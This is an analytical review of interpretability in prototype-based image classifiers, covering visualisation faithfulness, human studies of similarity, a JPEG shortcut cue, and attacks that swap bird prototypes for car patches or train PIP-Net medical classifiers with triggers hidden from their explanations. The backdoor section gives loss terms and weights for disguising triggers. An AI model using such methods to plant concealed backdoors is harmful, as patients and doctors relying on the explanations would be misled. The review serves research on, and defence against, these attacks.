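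### Drawing a more accurate picture

One can also keep the network and replace the box. *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (2023) compared ProtoPNet's and ProtoTree's boxes with methods that trace a similarity score back through the network to the pixels. Two of these methods, SmoothGrad and Prototypical Relevance Propagation (PRP), produced more faithful image patches. The inaccurate boxes could also make a network look biased towards the background when it was using the bird. They may therefore explain some of the background matches that Nakka and Salzmann found in ProtoPNet.

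For this reason, Schlinge and colleagues chose PRP for their comparison of prototype networks. They note that ProtoPool and PIP-Net had used the same simple enlargement as ProtoPNet. *ProtoMask* (2025) instead restricts each picture to a segmentation mask, an outline of an object or one of its parts. This works only as well as the masks do, and when the masks covered most of the object, the prototypes did too. The review *This looks like what?* (2025) still lists inaccurate visualisation as an obstacle to interpreting these models.

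A better visualization can reveal that a score depends on the background, but it can't prevent an attacker from changing the background. If a network's receptive fields cover the whole photograph, a complete visualization would have to include every pixel.

### PixPNet: a smaller receptive field

In PixPNet, Carmichael and colleagues change both the heatmap and the network. For the heatmap, an algorithm computes the exact receptive field of every grid position. Each pixel then gets the highest similarity score among the positions whose receptive fields contain it.

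To test these heatmaps, Carmichael and colleagues start with an image of random noise and restore the photograph's pixels one at a time, beginning with those the heatmap ranks highest. The sooner the prototype's original score returns, the better the heatmap has identified the relevant pixels. In a version of PixPNet based on VGG-13, restoring the score took 13.0% of the pixels with the new heatmap and 84.1% with ProtoPNet's enlarged map.

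PixPNet cuts the encoder off at an earlier layer. Fewer layers mean smaller receptive fields, but also less capacity to recognise complicated patterns. To balance the two, cuts in many standard encoders were tested on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, and the best ones were used for CUB. PixPNet also compares vectors by cosine distance and scores each species by adding up only the scores of its own ten prototypes.

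| Encoder and cut | Average receptive field | Accuracy on CUB | Stability under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-13, fourth pooling layer | 9.7% of the photograph | 75.3% | 45.0% |
| VGG-16, fifth pooling layer | 52.5% | 79.8% | 51.6% |
| VGG-19, fifth pooling layer | 70.4% | 80.1% | 64.2% |
| ResNeXt, third stage | 100% | 81.8% | 64.7% |

Carmichael and colleagues say that PixPNet improves interpretability "without sacrificing accuracy", but this depends on the version of the model. The most accurate one has receptive fields that cover the whole photograph, so it doesn't localise prototypes any better than ProtoPNet. The one that confines each match to about a tenth of the photograph is 6.4 points less accurate. An earlier version of the paper, *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023), shows a similar drop in accuracy for cars, from 86.4% to 80.1%, when the average receptive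 field shrinks from 70.4% to 15.8% of the photograph.

PixPNet compares more favorably with other prototype networks. Its accuracy with VGG-16 is 79.8%, close to the best published 80.2% for ProtoPNet, although ProtoPNet had the advantage of photographs cropped to the bird. Carmichael and colleagues also found that ProtoPNet's original code lets accuracy on the test photographs influence training, which can inflate the published figure. They tuned PixPNet on separate photographs.

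The restriction guarantees that a patch vector cannot change unless the attacker changes a pixel in its receptive field, however large the perturbation budget. If an attacker changes only pixels outside the receptive field of a prototype's best match, that match keeps its score. Sacha and colleagues' attack would therefore fail completely if the box covered the whole receptive field.

However, the guarantee doesn't fix the location of the best match, because the attacker can still raise the score at another position above the old one, as in the Head on Stomach experiment. Changes elsewhere in the photograph can also change the label by raising the scores of other species' prototypes. And the guarantee covers little of the photograph when the receptive field is large. With the VGG-16 version, the receptive field of a match at the centre of the grid excludes only about 10% of the pixels.

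Smaller receptive fields may even make matches easier to disturb. Huang and colleagues' stability score, in the last column of the table, falls from 64.7% to 45.0% as the receptive field shrinks. Carmichael and colleagues call the decrease marginal, but 19.7 percentage points seems larger than that. The encoders also differ in other ways, so receptive field size may not be the only cause. Carmichael and colleagues tested only random noise, not an adversarial perturbation, though a 2026 robustness test includes PixPNet.

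### Prototype networks built on transformers

Cutting off the later layers doesn't help with a vision transformer, because a single attention layer can spread information from each patch to every other patch. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) shows two bird photographs in which a ProtoPNet with a transformer encoder highlights mostly the background.

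*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) measured how far transformer-based prototype networks depend on evidence from outside the regions they highlight. It fed each highlighted region through the transformer with all other patches removed. On CUB, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 42.6% for a transformer-based ProtoPNet and from 82.5% to 0.7% for ProtoViT.

This is partly because the networks had not been trained on isolated regions. Tomczyk and colleagues therefore retrained the last layers on such regions, which raised ProtoPNet's accuracy to 54.3% and ProtoViT's to 15.4%. The accuracy of PDiscoFormer, a transformer that learns to divide objects into parts, rose from 55.9% to 85.1%, close to its original 88.8%. PDiscoFormer had been using evidence from elsewhere in the photograph but could classify almost as accurately without it.

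In a second test, they painted over a highlighted region with the photograph's mean colour and left the rest unchanged. ProtoPNet still assigned the region 83.7% of its original evidence, and ProtoViT 82.5%. The explanation shown to a user could therefore cite a part of the bird as strong evidence when that part is no longer in the picture.

IsoPartFormer divides the bird into up to six parts and encodes each using only its own patches. It also scores pairs of parts, and the total for a species is the exact sum of the part and pair scores. Removing the other parts changed a part's evidence by 0.0%. Accuracy on CUB was 91.9%, compared with 92.6% for the same model with unrestricted attention. This drop is much smaller than PixPNet's with its smallest receptive fields.

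If the part boundaries are fixed, this gives a guarantee, like PixPNet's, that changes outside a part cannot alter the vector that represents it. But the boundaries come from a transformer's features, which can depend on the whole bird, so an attacker might be able to change which patches count as the head by changing pixels elsewhere. Tomczyk and colleagues tested their network by removing parts and swapping them between photographs, but did not run a gradient-based attack against the boundaries.

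## When the network and people disagree about what looks similar

Hoffmann and colleagues require a readable prototype network to treat two patches as similar if and only if a person sees them as similar.

They derive it from a definition of interpretability, under which a system must describe its decisions simply enough for a person to understand, in terms that mean something to that person, and the description must match what the system computes. When one birdwatcher tells another that this beak looks like that one, the comparison helps because both see the resemblance for the same reasons. If the network's similarity scores depended on something else, the user would have to find it in the patch vectors, which nobody can read.

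This argument concerns why the network and people judge patches to be similar, but the equivalence only requires their judgments to match. A person who judges by shape and a network that judges by colour could agree on every pair of patches anyone has checked, then disagree about a bird with the right shape and the wrong colour. The equivalence is also an idealisation, since similarity comes in degrees and people disagree about it. A more realistic requirement is that high scores usually correspond to a resemblance most people can see.

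The network can give a high similarity score to patches that look nothing alike to a person, as in the Head on Stomach experiment or when a bird classifier cites pictures of cars. It can also give a low score to patches that look alike. Ordinary training encourages these low scores because it pushes patch vectors away from the prototypes of other species. Huang and colleagues give the example of a chipping sparrow prototype that has to match the chipping sparrow's wing but not the almost identical wing of a field sparrow.

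### Compression as a hidden cue

Hoffmann and colleagues tested this other direction with JPEG compression, which shrinks image files by discarding fine detail and leaves faint artefacts. They picked 100 of CUB's 200 species at random, compressed all photographs of those species to 20% quality, and trained three ProtoPNets on the mixed dataset. They gave each network a compressed test photograph from one of the 100 species. If the network named the right species, they noted the prototype with the highest score and checked how that prototype scored on the same photograph without compression.

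In the examples from Hoffmann and colleagues, the scores dropped sharply even though the two versions of each photograph looked much the same to a person. The scores fell by different proportions, which changed the ranking of the prototypes, and the network often no longer cited the same ones. Hoffmann and colleagues show selected photographs and don't report an average drop, so the typical size of the effect is unclear.

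They do report accuracy for two whole test sets. In one, photographs of the same 100 species were compressed as in training, and in the other, none were compressed.

| Encoder | Compression in training | Accuracy, 100 species compressed | Accuracy, none compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | The 100 species | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | The 100 species | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | The 100 species | 81.1% | 49.6% |
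| ResNet-18 | Random half of all images | 74.7% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-34 | Random half of all images | 76.6% | 77.7% |
| VGG-19 | Random half of all images | 74.6% | 76.3% |

With the cue present, the networks were 2.6 to 4.7 percentage points more accurate than ProtoPNets trained and tested on ordinary photographs, even though compression had removed detail from the photographs of half the species. This is probably because a network that detects compression only has to choose among 100 species instead of 200.

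Removing the cue lowers accuracy almost entirely on the species whose photographs had been compressed, because photographs of the other 100 species are identical in both test sets. If the network gets about four in five of those right, they account for roughly 40 of the remaining 45 to 50 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy on the formerly compressed species would then be only about 9% to 18%. Unlike an explanation attack, removing the compression therefore changes the label in most cases, as well as the explanation.

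A user could not discover this from the explanation. Because of prototype projection, every training patch displayed for these species is also compressed. The user sees two beaks side by side with a high score and concludes that the beaks match. The score combines all the numbers in the patch vector, so it doesn't show how much comes from the beak and how much from the compression. The box doesn't help either, because it marks one location and the compression affects the whole photograph.

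Any classifier trained on this dataset could learn the same shortcut, so the accuracy figures don't show a weakness specific to prototypes. But people use interpretable models partly to catch shortcuts, and here the explanation made one look like ordinary bird recognition. An attacker who supplies some of the training photographs could deliberately create such a cue. Hoffmann and colleagues also suspect that the noise typical of MRI and ultrasound images would have similar effects.

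The remedy in the lower half of the table is easy to apply. During training, each image had a 50% chance of being compressed, whatever its species, so compression no longer predicted the label. The gap between the two test sets shrank to less than 2 points, and accuracy on uncompressed photographs stayed within 2 points of an ordinary ProtoPNet's. The scores became less erratic, though Hoffmann and colleagues say some of the problem remained. The developer also has to know about the artefact beforehand.

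### How people judge the matches

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on people in 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. It compared ProtoPNet and ProtoTree with two methods that highlight important image regions: GradCAM, which explains an already trained network, and BagNet, which is designed to add up evidence from small regions.

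In the *agreement* task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the *distinction* task, they saw explanations for four predictions about the same photograph and tried to pick the correct one, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that participants had to rely on the explanations. They also simplified the displays after pilot studies, and for ProtoPNet they kept the matched patches and left out most technical details.

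| Method, on CUB | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct prediction picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the model classified correctly. For every method, participants believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to read evidence as support for what one already assumes. An attacker who changes the label could benefit, because the accompanying explanation wouldn't have to be very good.

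However, the study doesn't show that the explanations caused the belief. It had no group without explanations, because the species names were hidden and such a group would have had nothing to judge. Some participants may have tended to answer "correct" regardless of what they saw. ProtoPNet also did better than the term "confirmation bias" suggests. Participants believed 53.6% of its wrong predictions, the lowest rate in the study. It also had the largest difference in belief between correct and wrong predictions, at 19.6 points compared with 5.2 for GradCAM. The 53.6% rate is close to chance, so participants were mostly unable to recognise the errors but weren't strongly persuaded by them.

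Participants still valued explanations. They wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would switch to it for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how similar the matched patches looked. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.06) with ProtoTree's scores. *This looks like what?* reproduces one of their examples, in which ProtoTree gave scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that may look dissimilar to a person. If most of ProtoTree's scores lie in such a narrow range, that alone would weaken the correlation, but users still couldn't use the scores to tell good matches from bad ones.

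The evidence about ProtoPNet is weaker than Kim and colleagues make it sound. They report rank correlations of −0.25 in the distinction task and −0.52 in the agreement task, and infer a gap between the network's and people's judgments of similarity because neither correlation is significantly negative. They evidently expected agreement to produce a negative number, perhaps because they ranked the best match as number 1. The reported p-values, 0.49 and 0.12, are consistent with only ten data points, which may be the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few points, even a correlation of −0.52 isn't significant, so the result is compatible with either no agreement or a fair amount of it.

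*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE's design for other reasons. It argues that people give unreliable answers when they rate vague qualities on a fine scale, and that HIVE hid the scores the networks use to reach a decision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their groups were small and that a realistic test would involve experts, such as ornithologists. But complexity alone doesn't explain the poor results for ProtoTree. Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, but did no better than chance when they judged ProtoTree's predictions.

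### Checking matches against annotated bird parts

Huang and colleagues wanted a measure that doesn't depend on individual opinions, so they used CUB's part annotations. Besides the stability score, they computed a consistency score, which tests whether a prototype matches the same part in different photographs of its species.

For each prototype $j$ and part $i$, let $a_{ij}$ be the share of the species' test photographs in which the part lies inside the 72 × 72 pixel box around the best match. The prototype counts as consistent if at least one part reaches 80%. With $M$ prototypes in total, the score is

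$$S_{\text{con}}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\max_i a_{ij}\ge 0.8\}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A prototype that lands on the head in nine photographs out of ten passes, and one that moves between wing, belly and feet fails.

| Network | Consistency across five encoders |
|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0% to 21.5% |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1% to 31.6% |
| ProtoPool | 32.4% to 48.5% |
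| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9% to 61.4% |
| TesNet | 46.8% to 63.1% |
| Huang and colleagues' redesign | 56.5% to 72.0% |

More than two thirds of ProtoPNet's prototypes therefore don't consistently match the same part of the bird. Its stability scores are much higher, so random noise often leaves a match where it was, but the match in the next photograph may be somewhere else. A user who learns from one explanation that a prototype stands for the head can't rely on that for the next bird.

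These figures may be somewhat too harsh. As the formula is written, a part hidden in more than a fifth of a species' photographs can never reach the threshold. A prototype that responds to red feathers anywhere on the body would fail, although people could easily understand it. The boxes also come from ProtoPNet's enlarged score map, which can misplace the evidence.

The score is also too lenient in a more important way, because it measures where a prototype matches but not why. A prototype that always matched the beak would get a perfect score even if its similarity score was determined by image compression.

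The redesign improved consistency without lowering accuracy. With ResNet-34, consistency was 70.6%, compared with ProtoPNet's 15.1%. Part of the gain came from letting each prototype count only towards its own species. This eases the conflict over the sparrows' wings, since a chipping sparrow prototype can match a field sparrow without lowering the field sparrow's total. With this change, the average prototype had 8.5 close neighbours among the prototypes of other species, up from 3.9. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) reports further consistency gains of 3.8 to 9.4 points over earlier networks across four encoders.

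### Training on altered views

Nauta and colleagues train PIP-Net on pairs of altered views so that it learns parts that "correlate better with human vision". This training begins before the network learns any labels. Baniecki and Biecek write its full training loss as

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda_C\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda_A\mathcal{L}_A+\lambda_U\mathcal{L}_U$$

where $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classification error. The alignment term $\mathcal{L}_A$ rewards the network for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both views. The uniformity term $\mathcal{L}_U$ keeps it from satisfying that demand by using one prototype for everything.

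The alterations are based on the assumption that if a patch looks the same to people after a change, its prototype should stay the same too. The random compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' remedy worked on a similar principle, although their training used only the labels.

Even so, PIP-Net's prototypes aren't always coherent. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) builds on PIP-Net and looks for prototypes whose best-matching patches fall into separate groups, in order to split each prototype into separate concepts.

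### Telling users which property matched

Another approach keeps the network's measure of similarity and tries to explain to users how it differs from their own. *This Looks Like Those* shows several training patches for each prototype instead of one. If the patches are all the same shade of blue but have different shapes, the user can guess that colour matters.

In an earlier paper than PIP-Net, Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, measured the influence of five properties: hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. They weaken or change one property of a photograph and record how far the prototype's score falls at the same position. If $g$ is the original score and $\hat g_i$ the score after changing property $i$, the importance of that property is

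$$\phi_i=g-\hat g_i$$

To make the five numbers comparable, they adjusted the alterations until each moved the encoder's output by the same average distance. They also computed an overall importance for each prototype by averaging over the training photographs, giving more weight to those that matched it well.

One prototype showed a red webbed foot. A person would probably expect the webbing to matter, but the scores pointed to hue, and the best matches from other species were red feet. Another prototype showed a red eye, yet black-eyed birds matched it well because the network was responding to the dark and light stripes around the eye. A user who saw only the training patch would have misunderstood both prototypes.

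Nauta and colleagues did not run a user study. They argue that users can't say what matters to a network, which is true, but a study could still have tested whether the scores help people predict its behaviour. The method also covers only the properties on its list. Its texture alteration removes fine noise and would probably weaken compression artefacts too. If the network relied on those artefacts, the user would be told that texture was important and might assume this meant plumage.

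### Separating colour from shape

*LucidPPN* (Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues, 2024) separates colour from shape and texture within the network. One branch receives a greyscale photograph and scores shape and texture. The other receives a shrunken colour image and processes each pixel separately, so its score depends on colour but not shape. The network multiplies the two scores at each position, so a match needs a high score from both branches. The user sees grey patches that show shape and texture, and a bar that shows colour.

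To test the separation, Pach and colleagues changed the hue of CUB photographs while preserving brightness. PIP-Net's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 53.0%, and LucidPPN's from 81.9% to 71.7%. The greyscale branch alone stayed at 80.3% because it never receives hue. Even a large change to an image cannot affect this branch's scores if every pixel keeps its grey value. Ordinary adversarial noise alters grey values, so this guarantee offers little protection against PGD.

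Colour distinguishes many birds, so PIP-Net's large drop isn't a defect in itself. The problem is that users can't tell from its patches how much the network depends on colour.

Pach and colleagues also tested 60 people, showing half of them LucidPPN's explanations and the other half PIP-Net's. Participants saw the evidence for the two most likely species, without scores, and had to predict which one the network had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0% with PIP-Net, where guessing would give 50%. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.044, one-sided test). The study used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly, so it didn't test HIVE's finding that people believe wrong predictions.

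The separation slightly reduces accuracy on CUB, where LucidPPN averaged 81.5% over three training runs, compared with PIP-Net's 84.3%. On cars and flowers, LucidPPN was more than 3 points better. LucidPPN still handles shape and texture together, so compression artefacts, which alter brightness patterns, could pass through the greyscale branch unnoticed.

### Letting people correct the prototypes

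*Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (2022) introduced ProtoPDebug, in which a person looks at each prototype together with the images it matches strongly, and clicks on matches that depend on something irrelevant, such as the background. ProtoPDebug cuts out the irrelevant region and uses it to correct the network, over several rounds. One click can replace pixel-by-pixel annotations of many images, because an irrelevant feature affects a ProtoPNet's output only if some prototype responds to it.

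Prototype networks have an advantage over black boxes because a user can find and remove a shortcut without a separate explanation method, but only if the shortcut is visible. Someone inspecting the networks from the JPEG experiment would see beaks matched with beaks and have no reason to remove anything.

### Recent evaluations

*This looks like what?*, a 2025 review of the field, still described the gap between the networks' similarity scores and human judgments as unresolved. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) measures this gap by comparing input images with the prototypes chosen for them, using LPIPS and DISTS, two automatic measures designed to approximate human judgments of similarity. Across five datasets, its prototypes were on average 17.06% closer to the input images than those of the best earlier network. *Engram Memory Network* concedes that human judgments would be better. LPIPS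 and DISTS are themselves computed with neural networks, so a good result on ordinary photographs is weak evidence about deliberately manipulated images.

*DisParQ* (2026) tested this question with 120 people. In one task, they rated whether the pictures of a prototype showed a single consistent part. In the other, they saw a prototype beside a new image with four marked regions and had to choose the region where the model had located the prototype. The second task comes close to testing whether people and the model agree about similarity, because participants succeed only if the region they find most similar to the prototype is the one the model matched to it. Running this task on photographs before and after an attack like Head on Stomach would measure how much the attack reduces that agreement.

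## Tampering with a trained prototype network: car prototypes and hidden triggers

An attacker who controls the network can change its explanations for every image, instead of having to attack images one at a time. A hospital would face this threat if it bought a trained network from a stranger. Baniecki and Biecek studied two such attacks. In one, they replaced the prototypes of a trained bird classifier with patches from photographs of cars. In the other, they retrained medical classifiers so that a small pattern in the corner of an image would flip the diagnosis, while the explanation did not reveal the pattern.

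### Replacing birds with cars

The bird classifier was a ProtoViT with 2,000 prototypes, trained on CUB. In the simplest version of the attack, Baniecki and Biecek trained the network as usual but ran prototype projection on 8,144 photographs of cars instead of birds. ProtoViT requires each prototype's patch to come from an image of the prototype's species, so they randomly assigned the car photographs to bird species.

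Baniecki and Biecek got better results by attacking a network that had already learned good bird prototypes. They encoded every car photograph and found the car patches that scored highest against each prototype, whatever their assigned label. They then overwrote each prototype with the vectors of those patches and retrained the last layer. The table gives accuracy on CUB's test photographs, averaged over five runs, for three transformer encoders. The "unseen birds" are 2,044 photographs of 13 kinds of bird that they did not find in CUB, such as vultures and king penguins.

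| Encoder | Ordinary bird prototypes | Unseen birds, swapped in | Cars, used in training | Cars, swapped in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 74.5% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 68.6% | 77.8% |

With the CaiT encoder, swapping in cars lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, to almost the 85.8% that Ma and colleagues had published for the ordinary network. Training with car prototypes lowers accuracy by 9 to 16 points. The random assignment probably explains part of the difference, because it limits each species to about 41 car photographs, while the later search can use all 8,144.

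The resulting explanations are absurd. The DeiT-Small network recognises a least auklet mainly because the bird's eye resembles a car headlight, a match that scores 3.23 out of a possible 4. Other prototypes match black wings to black car doors, bird bellies to headlights, and blue birds to blue cars. Baniecki and Biecek warn that even these descriptions are guesses about what the network has learned.

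### Why accuracy survives

Prototypes act as reference points in the encoder's internal space. A surveyor can describe a position by its distances to three church towers or to three chimneys. Similarly, a list of similarities to car patches can contain enough information to tell two sparrows apart.

A simplified network shows how the last layer can make up for the swap. Suppose a single vector $z$ describes the photograph, and each similarity score is the dot product of $z$ with a prototype. If the prototypes are the rows of a matrix $P$ and the last layer's weights form a matrix $W$, the species totals are $WPz$. After the attacker replaces $P$ with car prototypes $P'$, the totals stay the same if the new weights satisfy

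$$W'P' = WP$$

Such weights exist whenever the car prototypes point in as many independent directions as $z$ has numbers. Then $P'$ has a left inverse $P'^{+}$, and $W' = WPP'^{+}$ solves the equation. With 2,000 prototypes and a few hundred numbers per vector, the condition is easy to meet, whatever the patches behind $P'$ look like to a person.

ProtoViT tolerates replaced prototypes less well because it keeps only each prototype's best match. A new prototype may select a different part of the bird, and the last layer can't undo that. Choosing the nearest car patches limits this effect. If the old and new vectors of a sub-prototype have cosine similarity $c$, its similarity to any patch can change by at most $\sqrt{2-2c}$, which is 0.32 for $c = 0.95$ and 1 for $c = 0.5$.

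Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) used the same idea constructively in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*. They described each input only by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and trained classifiers on those similarities. The anchors can come from outside the training distribution, as the cars do here. *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) found that accuracy rose with the number of anchors when the encoder stayed fixed. A single anchor, or one repeated many times, would lose most of the information.

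Prototype networks also have more prototypes than they need. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) introduced ProtoPool, whose accuracy on CUB stopped improving at about 200 prototypes, a tenth of ProtoViT's number. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025), Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues kept the encoder and prototypes of trained ProtoPNets fixed and computed the set of last layers that perform almost equally well. They could remove up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes while maintaining test accuracy on three datasets. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different.

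### What the swap shows about ordinary prototypes

Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable". Their experiment shows that you can't tell from a network's accuracy whether its prototypes mean anything. It also undermines projection as a criterion for interpretability, which Ma and colleagues had defended, because the car prototypes are also the vectors of real patches. The explanations are faithful, since the network computes its label from similarity to these prototypes, but they don't teach a birdwatcher anything.

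Replacing the bird prototypes with cars doesn't show that the original prototypes were uninformative. Whether people see the resemblance between a wing and its bird prototype is a separate question. Kim and colleagues and Huang and colleagues tested it directly, and the results were discouraging for several networks. Baniecki and Biecek didn't have participants rate the matches before and after the swap. If people could predict the network's matches about as well with cars as with birds, the case against ordinary prototypes would be much stronger.

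One result does suggest this, because unseen birds worked no better than cars with the CaiT encoder. If the network depended on resemblances between bird parts, other birds should make better substitutes. But the attack could choose from four times as many car photographs as bird photographs, so the comparison is uneven.

The car swap's obvious weakness as an attack is that users can see the cars. Baniecki and Biecek reply that small patches and confirmation bias may keep users from noticing. Prototypes from unseen birds would be much harder to notice, and they reduce accuracy by only 1.6 to 4.8 points.

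A user who has the training photographs can check more reliably. In an untampered network, each prototype equals the internal vector of some training patch after projection, so any prototype without an exact match is suspect. The attack doesn't change the encoder, so the user can easily repair the network by running the projection again on the right photographs and retraining the last layer. Someone who has only the finished network can't do this check or repair. That situation is common in medicine, where patient images are private.

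The attack doesn't work on every prototype network. PIP-Net has no projection step, so Baniecki and Biecek call it safe against this substitution, though they suggest someone could design another attack with the same goal. The network in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* has a projection step but no last-layer weights to retrain, so an attacker would probably have to alter the encoder to restore accuracy. Nobody appears to have tried this. Baniecki and Biecek tested only one network design on one bird dataset, and they leave other replacement images to future work.

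### Hiding a backdoor from the explanation

An interpretable model's explanation tends to reveal an ordinary backdoor. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) notes that explanation methods usually highlight the trigger as strong evidence for the false label. It introduces two ways to avoid this in networks with separate explanation methods. A *full disguise* keeps the explanation as it would be without the trigger, and a *red herring* draws attention to something else.

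Baniecki and Biecek adapted both to PIP-Net. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as benign or malignant and bone X-rays as normal or abnormal. They then made a copy of each trained network and fine-tuned the copy on every training image twice, once unchanged and once with a trigger and the opposite label. The original network served as a fixed reference. The copy minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\lambda_C\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda_{A,\neg T}\mathcal{L}_{A,\neg T}+\lambda_{A,T}\mathcal{L}_{A,T}+\lambda_{U,\neg T}\mathcal{L}_{U,\neg T}+\lambda_{U,T}\mathcal{L}_{U,T}$$

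where $T$ marks images with a trigger and $\neg T$ marks images without one.

- $\mathcal{L}_C$ is the classification error. It rewards the true label for a clean image and the false label for its triggered copy.
- $\mathcal{L}_{A,\neg T}$ keeps the copy's internal vectors for a clean image close to those of the original network, so that everyday explanations don't change.
- $\mathcal{L}_{A,T}$ pulls the copy's vectors for a triggered image towards the original network's vectors for the same image without the trigger. This term does the disguising.
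- The two $\mathcal{L}_U$ terms apply PIP-Net's usual uniformity term to clean and triggered images.

The alignment terms use the same formula as in PIP-Net's normal training, $-\sum_i\log(z'_i\cdot z''_i)$. Baniecki and Biecek set $\lambda_{A,\neg T}=2$ and $\lambda_{A,T}=4$ for the disguising attack, and $\lambda_{A,\neg T}=1$ and $\lambda_{A,T}=0$ for the red herring. Setting $\lambda_{A,T}$ to 0 removes the requirement that the explanation stay the same, without pushing it towards any particular place, so the explanation can show whatever supports the false label.

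An attack can't change the label without changing at least one prototype score, so it needs a change large enough to do this but small enough to look harmless. Suppose the prototypes found in a lesion give 5 points for benign and 3 for malignant. One more prototype worth 2.5 points for malignant would reverse the diagnosis and leave the rest of the explanation the same. Baniecki and Biecek show a similar case, where one plausible-looking prototype accounts for most of the change.

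They also aligned the explanations for both classes at once, which the earlier backdoors did not do. A doctor who reads "malignant" may ask why the network didn't choose "benign", and the answer could otherwise point to the trigger.

### Success rates and their limits

Baniecki and Biecek placed one of four small trigger patterns in a random corner of each image. The success rate is the share of triggered images whose predicted label changed. All figures are averages over three runs.

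| Task and encoder | Accuracy, disguising | Success, disguising | Accuracy, red herring | Success, red herring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin, ResNet-18 | 86.3% → 84.3% | 87.8% | 86.3% → 85.8% | 89.1% |
| Skin, ResNet-50 | 87.3% → 82.5% | 81.6% | 87.0% → 85.8% | 90.5% |
| Skin, ConvNeXt-T | 87.6% → 87.5% | 91.0% | 87.6% → 87.6% | 97.3% |
| Bone, ResNet-18 | 81.2% → 76.7% | 77.1% | 81.2% → 74.8% | 77.9% |
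| Bone, ResNet-50 | 82.2% → 76.9% | 74.6% | 82.2% → 79.5% | 84.5% |
| Bone, ConvNeXt-T | 82.6% → 80.2% | 83.6% | 82.6% → 82.2% | 95.8% |

ConvNeXt-T, the newest of the three encoders, was the easiest to attack. Its accuracy on clean skin lesion images barely changed, so a buyer who tested the network on such images would find nothing wrong. The ResNets lost more accuracy, especially on X-rays, though the largest loss (6.4 points) comes from a setting where the three runs differed widely. Disguising lowered the success rate in every row, which makes sense because the network has to meet an extra requirement.

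Baniecki and Biecek measure how far the explanations moved using the alignment loss, which is lower when an explanation is closer to the original network's. With the disguising attack, the loss was on average 1.3 times as high for triggered images as for clean ones. With the red herring, it was on average 26 times as high, although the ratio ranged from about 4.5 for one ResNet-18 to 88 for one ConvNeXt-T. The red herring also changed the explanations of clean images. In every row of the results, these explanations matched the original network's less closely than the disguised network's explanations of triggered images did. Someone who still had the original network could therefore detect a red herring by comparing the two networks' explanations of clean images.

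The evidence that the attack hides the trigger is weaker than the evidence that it changes the label. The success rate counts an attack as successful even if the explanation highlights the trigger, and we can't tell from an average loss how often that happened. Baniecki and Biecek show examples in which the trigger stays hidden, along with failures in which the explanation exposes it, the label stays the same, or both. They say failures were confined to a particular corner or a particular trigger pattern. They didn't test whether doctors would notice anything, and a doctor might see the trigger in the image without the explanation.

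### Why a look at the prototypes isn't enough

A careful buyer might check all of a PIP-Net's prototypes before using the network. This is feasible for one of the backdoored skin networks, which has only 70. For each prototype, the buyer would see the ten most similar patches from a collection of images. But if none of those images contains the trigger, the buyer will see only brown spots for a prototype that responds to both brown spots and the trigger.

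The buyer could instead examine explanations for individual images, but that reveals the backdoor only if one of the images has a trigger and the disguise fails. Another possible safeguard is PIP-Net's ability to abstain when an image matches none of its prototypes, but Baniecki and Biecek could not reproduce the published results for it. Their skin and bone networks accepted about 65% of bird photographs as familiar and never abstained.

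Existing defences may also depend on the evidence that the disguise removes. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) describes Februus, which uses a heatmap to find a suspected trigger and paints over it. If the heatmap highlights the lesion, Februus would paint over that instead. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) addresses backdoors that manipulate explanations, but for networks explained by a separate method.

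Baniecki and Biecek suggest that people could check a network with ProtoPDebug, by clicking on irrelevant matches. Donnelly and colleagues' method would make such corrections faster, because it takes only seconds to find an equally accurate network without the rejected prototype. It can also add randomly chosen training patches as new prototypes. Either tool could help against the car prototypes, which people can see, but a person can't reject a trigger that no picture shows. Nobody appears to have published a defence designed for either of Baniecki and Biecek's attacks.

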